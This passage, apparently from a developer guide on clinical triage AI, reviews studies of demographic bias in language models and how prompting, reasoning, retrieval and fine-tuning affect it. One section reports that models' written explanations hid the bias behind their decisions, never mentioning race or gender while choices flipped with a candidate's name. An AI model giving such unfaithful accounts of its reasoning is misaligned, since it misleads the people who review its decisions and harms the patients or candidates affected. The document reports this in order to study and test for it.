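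No instruction was reliably the best. With Mistral Small 24B, the warning from Tamkin's study left a racial gap of 4.1 points, while the other three left gaps of 13 to 15 points. With Gemini, the same warning left a gap of 10.8 points, while the request to check for hidden assumptions left a gap of 5.4 points.

Karvonen and Marks also tried chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and a strict limit, in which they told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. The table shows averages over the four instructions for the two commercial models they tested in every setting. The gap is the percentage of Black candidates accepted minus the percentage of white candidates accepted.

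| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash: accepted | Gemini 2.5 Flash: gap | GPT-4o: accepted | GPT-4o: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, yes or no | 80% | 0.5 points | 75% | 1.1 points |
| Meta details, yes or no | 49% | 8.4 points | 59% | 6.6 points |
| Meta details, reasoning first | 87% | 0.1 points | 80% | 3.9 points |
| Meta details, reasoning first, top-10% limit | 47% | 7.4 points | 20% | 4.6 points |

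Reasoning first seemed to remove most of the bias, but the top-10% limit brought much of it back. One possible reason is that both models accepted more candidates when they reasoned first, which left less room for bias, and the limit made them strict again. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o accepted more candidates with Meta's details and reasoning than with the simple prompt, yet it had a larger gap.

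Karvonen and Marks conclude that developers can't rely on prompting alone. Their results support this, but every realistic prompt they report contained an anti-bias instruction. The study therefore measures how much bias remained, but can't show how much the instructions removed. The instructions may even have caused some of the bias, if a reminder about discrimination leads a model to favour groups that often face it. The researchers suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were interacting with the instructions in this way, but the bias stayed about the same when they deleted those statements. A realistic prompt without an anti-bias instruction would be a better test.

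### Bias that the reasoning doesn't mention

The same models could also infer race from a candidate's college. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are in the same two cities and mostly white. With Meta's details and the anti-bias instructions in the prompt, the four open-weight models favoured candidates from the Black colleges by an average of 2.4 to 7.6 points. The largest single gap was 13.1 points, for Mistral when the prompt asked it to check for hidden assumptions.

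A college also suggests prestige and a field of study, so race may not explain the whole gap. The best evidence that race mattered is that altering the models' internal signals for race, through activation editing, greatly reduced the gap.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias in the tests with names. The researchers searched the explanations for words about race and gender and also had GPT-4o review them. Neither check found any mention of race or gender. They also looked at 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name changed, and its reasoning never referred to either.

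Claude assessed the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. In both explanations, it praised the candidate's long experience and raised concerns about the military background and untidy formatting. But it judged Williams worth interviewing "despite some format issues" and rejected Baker partly because of his "outdated resume format". Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, but Claude favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points overall in that test. A manager who read only one of the explanations would have had no reason to suspect bias.

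In triage, a nurse may trust an urgency level more when it comes with sensible reasons. The developer can use the written reasoning to catch medical mistakes, such as a misread blood pressure, but has to compare the model's answers to look for bias.

### Fair because everyone gets the same answer

An instruction can also make a model useless while appearing to remove its bias. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) asked two small models, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, to admit or reject invented university applicants. Each application gave a name, a grade average, and how many activities and strong recommendation letters the applicant had.

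To measure bias, they had the model judge each profile four times, once each with an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a white name. An acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. The standard deviation of the four decisions, a measure of how much they vary, is 0 if all four agree, 0.433 if one differs and 0.5 if they split evenly. The bias score is the average standard deviation over all profiles, multiplied by 100, so it runs from 0 to 50.

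| Instruction | Gemma: bias score | Gemma: accepted | Llama: bias score | Llama: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 55% | 14.20 | 52% |
| Do not discriminate | 19.60 | 30% | 0.87 | 99% |
| Do not discriminate, as it is illegal and unethical | 23.07 | 42% | 0.05 | Almost 100% |
| It is very important that demographics have no influence | 5.49 | 4% | 0.00 | 100% |
| We do not support affirmative action | 0.00 | 0% | 16.52 | 80% |

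The plain request not to discriminate raised Gemma's bias score from 13.54 to 19.60 and nearly halved its acceptance rate. Gemma got a perfect score with the statement about affirmative action because it rejected everyone, while Llama got its perfect score by accepting everyone. In a similar test on hiring, most of the instructions made Gemma reject every applicant.

Gemma's score of 5.49 is also misleading. After the instruction, Gemma accepted just 3.75% of applications, which limits the score to about 6.5. It would reach that maximum if it accepted each successful profile under only one of its four names, because that would affect 4 × 3.75% = 15% of profiles and give a score of 0.15 × 43.3. Gemma was therefore close to the maximum, whereas before the instruction it scored 13.54 out of a possible 49 or so. The bias score fell, but the name mattered more for the few profiles that Gemma still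 accepted.

A developer should therefore report the acceptance rate alongside any measure of bias. For the triage tool, this is the share of patients in each group that it marks urgent. The developer should also report accuracy, which Nguyen and Tan couldn't measure because there were no correct decisions for their invented applicants. Their models were also very small. Larger models usually follow instructions better, but the clinical tests show that size doesn't guarantee an instruction will work.

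### Instructions in clinical tests

Early reviews of the medical evidence were hopeful. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024. Seven tried to reduce bias, and six of those reported some success. They wrote that prompting "showed promise" but noted that there was little quantitative evidence for this.

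Only four of the seven studies used prompting, all with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and their methods had little in common. One used prompts to make invented patients for medical teaching more diverse, and another reduced bias by giving the model more context. Neither result is much help in predicting whether a triage model will ignore a patient's race when told to.

Young and Matthews' triage audit is a more direct test. They ran the same 9,346 pairs of records with a plain prompt, with an anti-bias instruction, and with a request to reason through the complaint, vital signs and likely need for resources before choosing a level. The net gap in the table, calculated from the audit's flip rates and ratios, is the percentage of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level minus the percentage in which the man did. A negative number means men got the less urgent level more often.

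| Model | Net gap: plain | Net gap: instruction | Net gap: reasoning first | Same level as the nurse (plain → instruction → reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 44.3% → 44.3% → 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 36.4% → 34.3% → 34.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | −4.2 | −3.5 | 37.4% → 31.1% → 28.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 35.0% → 30.6% → 32.7% |
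| Nemotron 3 Super | −1.8 | −1.0 | −3.4 | 35.2% → 33.8% → 17.7% |

The instruction helped only with Gemini, where it cut the gap by about two-thirds without changing agreement with the nurses. It barely affected DeepSeek, which started with the largest gap. GPT-4.1 Nano had treated men and women almost equally, but the instruction made it give men the less urgent level more often.

Flip rates rose sharply in two models, from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano. Young and Matthews interpret this as greater sensitivity to gender. Instability seems a more likely explanation for Mistral, because its flips were almost equally common in both directions. Young and Matthews measured the instability floor only for Gemini, so the cause remains uncertain.

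A longer, more specific instruction doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) used a prompt for children's triage that listed 16 things the model should not use, including race, insurance, housing and neighbourhood income, and then added one such detail at a time to each case. Even with random word choice switched off, Qwen2.5 7B assigned a different urgency level in 16.02% of comparisons.

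The comparison record had no added context, so some changes may be a reaction to the extra text. The list is also debatable because it included previous hospital stays. One of the test details was a stay within the past 30 days for a related complaint, which might reasonably make an experienced nurse worry more about that child. If a developer's own list bans details like this, a model that follows it perfectly will be less safe.

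Instructions also did little to stop small models from reacting to how patients describe their symptoms. *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (Choudhury and Saha, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 300 medical questions, each written in three patient voices with the same correct answer. Each model answered every version under three prompts, for a total of 8,100 responses: a plain prompt, one with two worked examples, and one with an instruction to focus on clinical evidence and ignore writing style or background unless clinically relevant.

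| Model | Correct answers (plain → instruction) | Same answer to all three voices (plain → instruction) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.4% → 39.9% | 47.0% → 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.8% → 48.6% | 45.3% → 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.3% → 56.2% | 57.3% → 57.7% |

The instruction didn't significantly improve accuracy in any model, and the smallest model became less consistent. Choosing the largest model helped far more than changing the prompt. No physician checked that the three versions of each question were medically equivalent, so some changed answers may have been justified. The voices also didn't represent particular demographic groups. The study tests whether a model can ignore how a patient speaks, which is one way bias reaches a triage tool.

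### Can reasoning reduce bias?

Chain of thought could plausibly help because a model produces each word from all the text before it, including its own. If it first writes that the patient has a fast pulse and low blood pressure, those facts may have more influence on the urgency level it assigns. But the same model writes the reasoning after reading the patient's race and sex, so its choice of which facts to stress may already be biased.

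Reasoning has reduced bias in some non-clinical tests. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tested 11 models with questions that hint at a person's group through typical characteristics instead of naming it. Chain of thought cut the bias score by 92% for Qwen3 32B and 57% for Mistral 7B, but the score for Phi-4-mini rose slightly, from 0.28 to 0.30.

In medicine, the most favourable evidence comes from Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*. They used 286 diagnostic puzzles from the journal *Radiology* and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a diagnosis from the patient's history plus either a written description of the scan or the scan itself. The researchers ran every version three times with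 each of three prompts, for a total of 123,552 responses:

- A basic prompt asked for the most probable diagnosis.
- A "self-consistency" prompt asked the model to repeat its diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results.
- A chain-of-thought prompt added "Please think step by step for the provided case."

The researchers compared accuracy between groups and found ten statistically significant differences with the basic prompt, four with self-consistency and none with chain of thought. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between prompts. They concluded that chain of thought may help reduce bias.

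The counts are weaker evidence than they look. The study made 288 comparisons without correcting for their number and found 14 significant differences, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual threshold. Each prompt accounted for 96 comparisons, so about five significant results per prompt would be unsurprising even if no model were biased. Each group's result also appears in several comparisons, so one unusual result can produce several significant differences.

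A count of significant results also doesn't measure whether a gap got smaller. When GPT-5 read women's scans, its accuracy was 2.6 percentage points lower for Black patients than for white patients with the basic prompt, and 1.1 points lower with chain of thought. For men, the same gap grew from 1.5 to 2.1 points. Neither gap was statistically significant with chain of thought, even though the gap for men had grown. A better test would compare the size of each gap with and without reasoning on the same cases.

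Young and Matthews' triage results are much worse. Reasoning increased the net gap for four of the five models and reduced agreement with the nurses for all five. DeepSeek's net gap almost doubled because its flip rate rose from 12.0% to 57.5%, even though the ratio of women to men who got the less urgent level fell from 2.15 to 1.35. Gemini's gap disappeared only because it put 93% of patients in level 1.

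That result is so extreme that it may partly reflect errors in the software that reads the answers. A step-by-step answer can mention several urgency levels before the final one, and a program that picks up the wrong number would record strange levels and many false flips. Developers who ask the model to reason first should compare a sample of the recorded levels with the full answers.

The radiology and triage studies also used different tasks and models. A radiology puzzle has a single correct diagnosis, so different lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer. A borderline triage case requires a judgement about risk, and a small change in emphasis can move it up or down a level. GPT-5 can reason before answering without a special prompt, while Young and Matthews describe all five of their models as standard ones that reason only on request. If a model has a built-in reasoning setting,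 developers should test that setting as well as the prompt, since higher settings reduced but didn't eliminate the effect of stigmatising notes.

### Why an instruction works in one test and fails in another

Some studies measure only the bias that remains when a model is given an instruction. Others compare the model with and without the instruction, and these often find that it helps. In *ImplicitBBQ*, a safety instruction reduced indirect bias by 59% on average, though the effect varied across models. *RupeeBias* (2026), a test of economic advice for people in India, added the sentence "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased." This usually reduced bias but increased it in some models.

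*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) told two models not to penalise students for informal or non-standard English, but both still did, with effects from medium to very large. The study argues that the bias is too deep for instructions to override. The remaining penalty is large enough to make the instruction inadequate for grading, but the instruction may still have reduced it.

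Proxies also limit what an instruction can do. An instruction to ignore race can only work if the model connects the relevant detail with race, and Tonneau and colleagues found that a model can treat dialect speakers differently without recognising their race. Naming the proxy may not help. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gave four models real mortgage applications that differed in the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B cited credit history about equally often for all neighbourhoods. When told to disregard neighbourhood demographics, it cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in 10 of 15 combinations of state and group. In Illinois, for example, it cited credit history for 56.8% of applications from Asian neighbourhoods and 44.3% of the matching ones. None of the three anti-bias prompts reduced disparities in all four models.

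The number of close decisions also matters. In Karvonen and Marks' simple test, models accepted most candidates, so almost any instruction would have appeared to work. An emergency department has many borderline patients, which makes it more like their realistic test. The instruction also has to work alongside everything else in the prompt, so a tool that adds four pages of hospital guidelines may behave differently from the short prompt the developer first tested.

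### How to test an instruction

The developer can base the instruction on the clinicians' list of defensible differences. "Ignore demographics" would rule out age and sex, so a better instruction might tell the model to use them only where they change the medical risk, and never to use race, religion or insurance. The developer can then write a few versions and compare them with two controls. The first is the product's prompt with no anti-bias instruction, and the second adds a neutral sentence of similar length, such as a request to read the record carefully. The second control shows whether any extra text would have had the same effect.

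A team testing different wordings of a fairness instruction should first divide its past cases into two sets, keeping all versions of a patient's record in the same set. It should use the first set to improve the instruction and hold out the second for a single final test, because the best of 20 wordings may have scored highest by luck. Both sets need plenty of borderline patients and full records, with every cue to a patient's group that real records contain. Both should be run with the product's complete prompt.

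The main result is how much the instruction changes the gap between groups:

change in gap = (women marked urgent − men marked urgent, with the instruction) − (women marked urgent − men marked urgent, without it)

Each term is a percentage of the same cases, run several times in random order. The developer needs a margin of error for this change, not just a separate significance test for each prompt, because a gap can go from significant to non-significant while barely changing in size, as in the radiology results.

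Suppose the developer tests two instructions on held-out cases in which each patient appears twice, once as a man and once as a woman. Half of the patients really are urgent. These numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Men marked urgent | Women marked urgent | Gap | Urgent patients caught: men | Urgent patients caught: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 48% | 42% | 6 points | 88% | 78% |
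| Instruction A | 25% | 24% | 1 point | 47% | 46% |
| Instruction B | 48% | 45% | 3 points | 88% | 84% |

Instruction A produces the smallest gap, but it makes the tool miss more than half of the urgent patients of both sexes. Instruction B removes only half of the gap, but with it the tool catches more urgent women and no fewer urgent men. The developer should choose B and look for another way to reduce the remaining three-point gap. Instruction A would also exceed the limit on missed urgent patients that the developer set when choosing a model.

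The developer should compare results with and without reasoning, and repeat the comparison with and without the chosen instruction, because the two can interact. The developer should also record how long each answer takes and how often the model reaches its output limit before giving a triage level. A triage nurse can't wait long for an answer, and if the model fails on the most complicated records, some of the sickest patients won't get a level.

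## Adding guidelines, documents and past cases through retrieval

Instructing the triage tool's model to ignore race doesn't give it facts it lacks. If the model learned from old web pages that Black patients need a different kidney formula, someone has to give it the current one. Retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), does this by searching a chosen collection of documents and adding the passages it finds to the prompt. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so any API customer can use it.

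### How retrieval works

Suppose a hospital wants the tool to follow its 600 pages of emergency guidelines. The developer's software prepares them once:

1. It splits the guidelines into short passages. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, used passages of about 250 words.
2. An embedding model, which is usually much smaller than the language model, turns each passage into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
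3. The software stores the passages and their numbers in an index.

When a patient arrives, two more steps follow:

4. The embedding model turns the patient's record into numbers too, and the software picks the passages with the closest match, often three to five of them.
5. The software puts those passages in the prompt with the record, and the language model answers.

An older kind of search counts shared words instead, so it may miss a passage on "myocardial infarction" when the record says "heart attack". *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a retrieval system for the guidelines of NICE, which sets standards for care in England.

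The model may not use what the search finds. *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* (2025) notes that models can misread the added passages or overlook those in the middle of a long prompt. The system it describes answers patients' questions before surgery using a hospital's own list of questions and answers, and doesn't let a model write clinical replies. Two patients whose questions match the same entry should therefore get the same advice, but a triage tool can't work this way because every patient's record is different.

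### What a guideline can correct

Retrieval is best suited to correcting false or outdated claims, such as the race-based ones that Omiye and colleagues found in chatbots' answers, because a passage of current guidance can directly contradict them.

A guideline may not stop a model from treating identical cases differently. A chest pain guideline lists the warning signs, but the model still has to decide whether a patient's account matches them. If it gives men's descriptions more weight than women's, it can use the same guideline for both and still rate the woman's case as less urgent. Precise rules, such as a cut-off for blood oxygen, probably leave less room for this bias than a vague phrase like "severe pain".

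Few studies have tested directly whether guidelines reduce clinical bias. Perlis, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Clinical decision support for bipolar depression using large language models*. They wrote 50 cases of bipolar depression, and three specialists ranked the best drugs for each. GPT-4 Turbo then answered every case 20 times with an excerpt from a 2023 US guideline in its prompt and 20 times without it. Each set of 20 included five answers for each combination of two races and two sexes. The excerpt was short enough to need no search.

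| Patient | Chose the specialists' top drug: no guideline | Chose the specialists' top drug: with guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 20.4% | 50.4% |
| Black women | 24.4% | 48.4% |
| White men | 25.2% | 53.2% |
| White women | 23.6% | 51.2% |
| All | 23.4% | 50.8% |

The guideline roughly doubled the model's accuracy for every group, but the largest gap between groups was 4.8 percentage points both with and without it. The model was least accurate for Black men without the guideline and for Black women with it. The gap with the guideline was statistically significant, but Perlis and colleagues suspect it arose by chance because they see no reason for the guideline's text to introduce bias. Their suspicion is reasonable because the gap amounts to 12 answers out of 250. The model ran at temperature 0, so its five answers to each case were probably almost identical, and two or three cases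 could have produced the whole gap.

The guideline also didn't make the model safer. The model's answers included a drug that the specialists considered poor or harmful 12.0% of the time with the guideline and 10.8% of the time without it, which is not a significant difference.

*Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems* (2025) found race and gender gaps in both the search and the answers. Filtering methods and a majority vote over several answers reduced the gaps and raised accuracy. Most guideline tests don't look for such gaps. For example, *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* tested six models on 50 questions from a German oral cancer guideline, but mainly measured accuracy, comprehensiveness and clarity.

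### Do added documents increase or reduce bias?

Outside medicine, there is more evidence, but it conflicts. *No Free Lunch* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) found that retrieval made models less fair. The researchers had two Llama models and two versions of GPT-4o retrieve from collections in which 0% to 100% of the samples were biased. The models predicted students' reading scores, answered questions about stereotypes and continued conversations. A collection with 20% biased samples was enough to produce biased answers, and a larger share generally made the bias worse.

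Biased material is unlikely to make up 20% of a hospital's guidelines, but it could make up that much of a collection of past triage decisions. Removing only the best-known biases may not be enough. GPT-4o became less fair on questions about race when the collection it retrieved from contained biased samples about nationality, even though the samples about race were fair.

More surprisingly, retrieval often reduced fairness even when every sample in the collection was fair. Hu and colleagues think this is because documents make models more confident. Some of their questions couldn't be answered from the text, such as which of two people is bad with technology. With documents in the prompt, models chose "I don't know" less often and named someone more often, which gave stereotypes more opportunity to affect the answer.

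The design of the test may explain part of this. The researchers made the fair samples from questions that did have an answer, so every sample ended by naming someone. A model that copied this pattern would stop answering "I don't know" whatever the documents were about. Another weakness is that girls do score higher than boys in reading on average, so accurate records of past students could widen the gap in a model's predictions on the reading test. Even so, a triage tool should be able to report that a record contains too little information, and the developer should check that adding guidelines doesn't make the tool guess instead.

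Parihar and Cheng found the opposite effect. They gave Llama 3 8B sentences with a missing word and two options, one of which fitted a stereotype. For each sentence, the bias score was:

score = max(0, log P(stereotyped word) − log P(other word))

P is the probability the model gives to a word. The average score fell from 2.72 without documents to 2.33 with passages from Wikipedia and 2.31 with ordinary web pages. When the model also had to reason step by step, the score rose to 3.41 with Wikipedia and 3.53 with web pages, compared with 2.77 for reasoning without documents. Parihar and Cheng conclude that varied documents dilute stereotypes and that reasoning reinforces them.

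However, the score also depends on how certain the model is. Suppose a model prefers the stereotyped word by 4 in half the sentences and the other word by 4 in the rest. It doesn't favour stereotypes overall, but its score is 2, because the formula counts every preference for the other word as zero. If extra text makes the model less certain and both preferences shrink to 3, the score falls to 1.5. If reasoning makes it more certain and they grow to 6, the score rises to 3. Changes in certainty could therefore explain some of both results. The reduction also didn't appear in every model, as Mistral 7B's score on the same test rose from 1.41 to 1.47 with Wikipedia and to 1.56 with web pages.

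The two studies tested different models, measured bias differently and used different kinds of text. Hu and colleagues used short samples made from the tests' own data, many of them deliberately biased, while Parihar and Cheng used longer passages of ordinary text. Neither study measured clinical decisions, so their results can't be used to predict whether a guideline would make a triage tool fairer.

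A third study suggests that the model and the form of the question both matter. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, asked seven models whether they agreed with 1,000 stereotyped sentences, with and without retrieved text. The table shows results for five of them, with web pages found by an embedding model as the retrieved text.

| Model | Agreed with stereotypes: no documents | Agreed with stereotypes: with web pages |
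|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 25.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 22.6% |

Documents made the small models worse and the larger ones slightly better, perhaps because larger models are better at judging what they read. But Llama 3 8B is also the model whose bias fell in Parihar and Cheng's main test. Both teams took sentences from the same collection of stereotypes, and each saw its effect with Wikipedia as well as web pages. The main difference was that one team asked the model to choose a word, while the other asked whether it agreed with a statement. A developer therefore can't assume that either result applies to urgency levels.

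### When the search treats groups differently

If changing a patient's name changes the numbers that represent the record, it can also change which passages the search finds. The model then receives different evidence for two patients who differ only in name.

*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four embedding models that ranked résumés by how well they matched a job advertisement. When the researchers changed each top-five candidate's name to one typical of another race or sex, an average of 45.75% of those résumés dropped out of the top five.

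Much of this was brittleness rather than bias, because switching to another name from the same group had a similar effect. With Mistral's embedding model, even replacing line breaks with spaces removed 72.76% of the top résumés. But there were also signs of bias. With the same model, changing a man's name to a woman's removed a résumé from the top results 63% of the time, compared with 28% for the reverse change. White men were most often the largest group among Mistral's top results, while white women were most often the largest among Cohere's.

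Seshadri and colleagues also had language models summarise the résumés. Depending on the model, changing the candidate's race altered features such as tone and reading ease in an average of up to about 17% of statistical comparisons, but changing gender had almost no effect. A tool that summarises records before searching them could therefore introduce differences in both the summaries and the search results.

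The triage tool uses the patient's record as the search query to select guideline passages for the prompt. The effect may be smaller than in hiring if the passages cover clearly different complaints. It may be larger if the collection contains thousands of similar past cases, because a tiny change in similarity can then reorder the results. The simplest remedy is to search with only the complaint, vital signs, age and sex, in a standard layout. Two records that differ only in name, race or insurance will then produce the same query.

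Choosing the most accurate retrieval method doesn't ensure the fairest results. *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared five retrieval methods and a model without retrieval on questions about Wikipedia topics. The most accurate option was not the fairest in any of the eight settings.

### Filtering and reordering the results

A developer can have a model check the retrieved passages before using them. Zhang, Li and colleagues designed a filter in which the model first rejects any passage that might bias the answer. It then rechecks the rejected passages and restores those essential to the question.

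With the filter, Llama 3 8B's agreement with stereotypes fell from 25.0% to 4.2%, while its accuracy on general factual questions barely changed. But agreement rose from 39.6% to 42.6% for Mistral 7B and from 22.6% to 25.6% for GPT-4o mini. One likely reason is that the filter mainly removes documents, so a model behaves more as it would without them. That would help Llama 3 8B, which was less biased without documents, but not GPT-4o mini, which was more biased.

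Summarising the passages first may also help. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo condense deliberately biased passages, the replies became less toxic, and this worked better than changing the search. In a clinical tool, however, a summary could leave out a dose or an exception, so clinicians would need to check it.

Fairness-aware ranking changes which documents the model receives and in what order. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) tested it with questions such as which philosopher had an impact, where the options were a man and a woman and both were correct. Their bias score runs from −1, if the model always picks the man, to 1, if it always picks the woman. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.07 without documents and −0.80 with one document from a collection that was mostly about men. Mistral 7B refused to answer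 all of the questions when it had no documents, but fewer than 1% when it had one, which supports Hu and colleagues' finding that documents make models more likely to choose.

The researchers then estimated how much each position in the list affects the answer. For two documents, their formula is:

output bias ≈ b + w₁E₁ + w₂E₂

Here b is the model's own bias, and E₁ and E₂ are the average bias of the documents in first and second place, from −1 (all about men) to 1 (all about women). The weights w₁ and w₂ measure the influence of each place. Suppose b = −0.05, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.3. If both documents are always about men, the predicted bias is −0.85. If the first is always about women and the second is always about men, it is 0.15. A program searches for the most relevant set of documents that keeps the predicted bias, averaged over all questions, between −0.1 and 0.1.

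With two documents, this method changed Llama's score from −0.80 to 0.02. Relevance fell to 0.89, on a scale where 1 means using the most relevant documents available. With five documents, the score improved from −0.66 to −0.13, and relevance fell only to 0.99. The method was less reliable in a test of political bias, where Gemma 2 9B hardly changed.

Including equal numbers of documents about men and women may not reduce the gender gap in answers. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that it didn't, possibly because most of the documents swapped were about people who weren't possible answers. A trained method cut the gap by 51%, but the gap widened in one of the nine topics, medicine. The medical questions often asked who had died of an illness, so they provide little evidence about treatment.

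These methods also work only when results from either group would answer the question equally well. A triage guideline has no male and female versions to balance, and sicker groups should be marked urgent more often. Reordering makes more sense for past cases, where the developer might use it to keep a search about a woman with chest pain from returning only men's cases.

### Adding similar past cases

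A prompt can include past cases that the model got wrong. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3 32B predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital. They built a library of about 400 patients whose outcomes the model had predicted wrongly. For each new patient, the software searched the library for people of similar age, sex and race, chose the one whose condition was most similar, and added that case and its true outcome to the prompt. About 30% of patients had no close enough match, so the software used the ordinary prompt for them.

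The AUC for distinguishing patients who died from those who survived rose from 0.806 to 0.873. An instruction to ignore age, sex and ethnicity had lowered it to 0.791. Some gaps between groups almost disappeared, as the table shows.

| Group | Deaths the model missed: ordinary prompt | Deaths the model missed: with a past case |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 30.6% | 25.9% |
| Women | 22.3% | 25.6% |
| White patients | 25.1% | 25.3% |
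| Black patients | 19.3% | 24.8% |
| Aged 18 to 59 | 14.3% | 17.0% |
| Aged 60 and over | 32.3% | 29.6% |

The gap between Black and white patients closed because the model missed more deaths among Black patients, with no benefit to white patients. The gap between men and women closed partly because the model missed more deaths among women. A developer who looked only at the gaps would count both changes as successes.

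The figures also contradict each other. Zhang, Long and colleagues report elsewhere that the model with past cases caught 85.0% of deaths overall. That means it missed 15.0%, which is impossible if it missed about 26% among both men and women. At least one set of figures must be wrong, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Some of the past cases carried a label for the type of bias behind the mistake, and these labels could bring back adjustments for race. In one example, the model lowered an Asian man's predicted risk of death from 0.55 to 0.45 and cited "racial overestimation bias in similar cases for non-white populations". It changed his score because of his race, as the old kidney formula did. The developer could avoid this by leaving out the bias labels and matching cases on medical details alone. The study didn't test that version, so it's unknown how much of the gain would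 remain.

The library has one advantage over the past cases that Lee and colleagues added to their triage prompts, because its answers were based on whether patients died rather than on nurses' unchecked decisions. A triage developer could similarly choose past cases where later outcomes or a panel of clinicians confirmed the correct triage level.

### What to check before release

The developer should run its counterfactual test in two ways. In the first, the software searches separately for each version of a record, as it normally would. In the second, it searches once, using a version that omits the patient's group, and gives the model the same passages with every version. Suppose women are marked urgent six percentage points less often than men in the first test, but only two points less often in the second. The search then accounts for about four points of the gap, which the developer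 can fix by changing the query. If the gap is still six points in the second test, the problem is in how the model reads the record or the guideline.

Each passage needs a publication date and a version number. The search picks the passage that best matches the query, not the newest one, so it can return an outdated kidney chapter instead of its replacement if both are in the index. The developer should delete old versions, then ask the tool about known false beliefs, such as the need to adjust kidney function estimates for race, and confirm that it finds and follows the current guidance.

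Clinicians should also check which patients the guidelines cover. A passage that gives pale skin as the only sign of poor circulation may not help with a patient with dark skin, and advice for adults may be wrong for a child or a pregnant patient. Where the guidelines have a gap, clinicians can write an extra passage or have the tool refer the patient to a nurse for a full assessment.

If the tool uses past cases, the developer should record how often the search finds a good match for each group. Only 1.1% of the intensive care patients were Asian, so a search that requires a match on race would probably leave many Asian patients without a similar case.

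## Retraining the model: fine-tuning and open-weight models

Fine-tuning continues the training of the triage tool's model on a small set of examples the developer has chosen. Unlike retrieval, which gives the model better material to read, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it might reduce a bias that instructions and guidelines leave in place.

### How fine-tuning works

Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service. The developer uploads a file of examples, each with a prompt and the answer the model should give. The provider adjusts the weights so that each desired answer becomes a little more probable, then makes the result available as a private version of the model. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. Developers can choose how many times training goes through the file and how large each adjustment is.

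To reduce bias, the developer can write paired cases with the same correct answer. For example, a record of chest pain appears once for a 58-year-old man and once for a 58-year-old woman, both labeled level 2. Suppose the model first gives level 2 a probability of 0.60 for the man and 0.40 for the woman. Training raises each probability roughly in proportion to its distance from 1, which is 0.40 for the man and 0.60 for the woman, so the woman's probability rises more and the gap narrows.

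Some pairs should have different answers. If the answers matched in every pair, the model could learn to ignore sex even when it is medically relevant, such as when a young woman has abdominal pain. Developers can use the clinicians' list of defensible differences to choose which pairs should differ.

Summaries have no single correct wording, so a set of preferred and rejected answers suits them better. For the 84-year-old woman in Rickman's study, the preferred summary would describe her poor mobility, and the rejected one would call her independent despite her limitations. A common method for training on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises this quantity:

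loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, π equals π₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred summary and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket rises to 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

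### Why past decisions make poor training answers

Fine-tuning a model on old triage records can teach it the nurses' biases. Hospitals hold thousands of these records, each already labelled with the level a nurse assigned. If the nurses recognised 90% of urgent cases in men but only 78% in women, a model that copied them perfectly would reproduce the 12-point gap.

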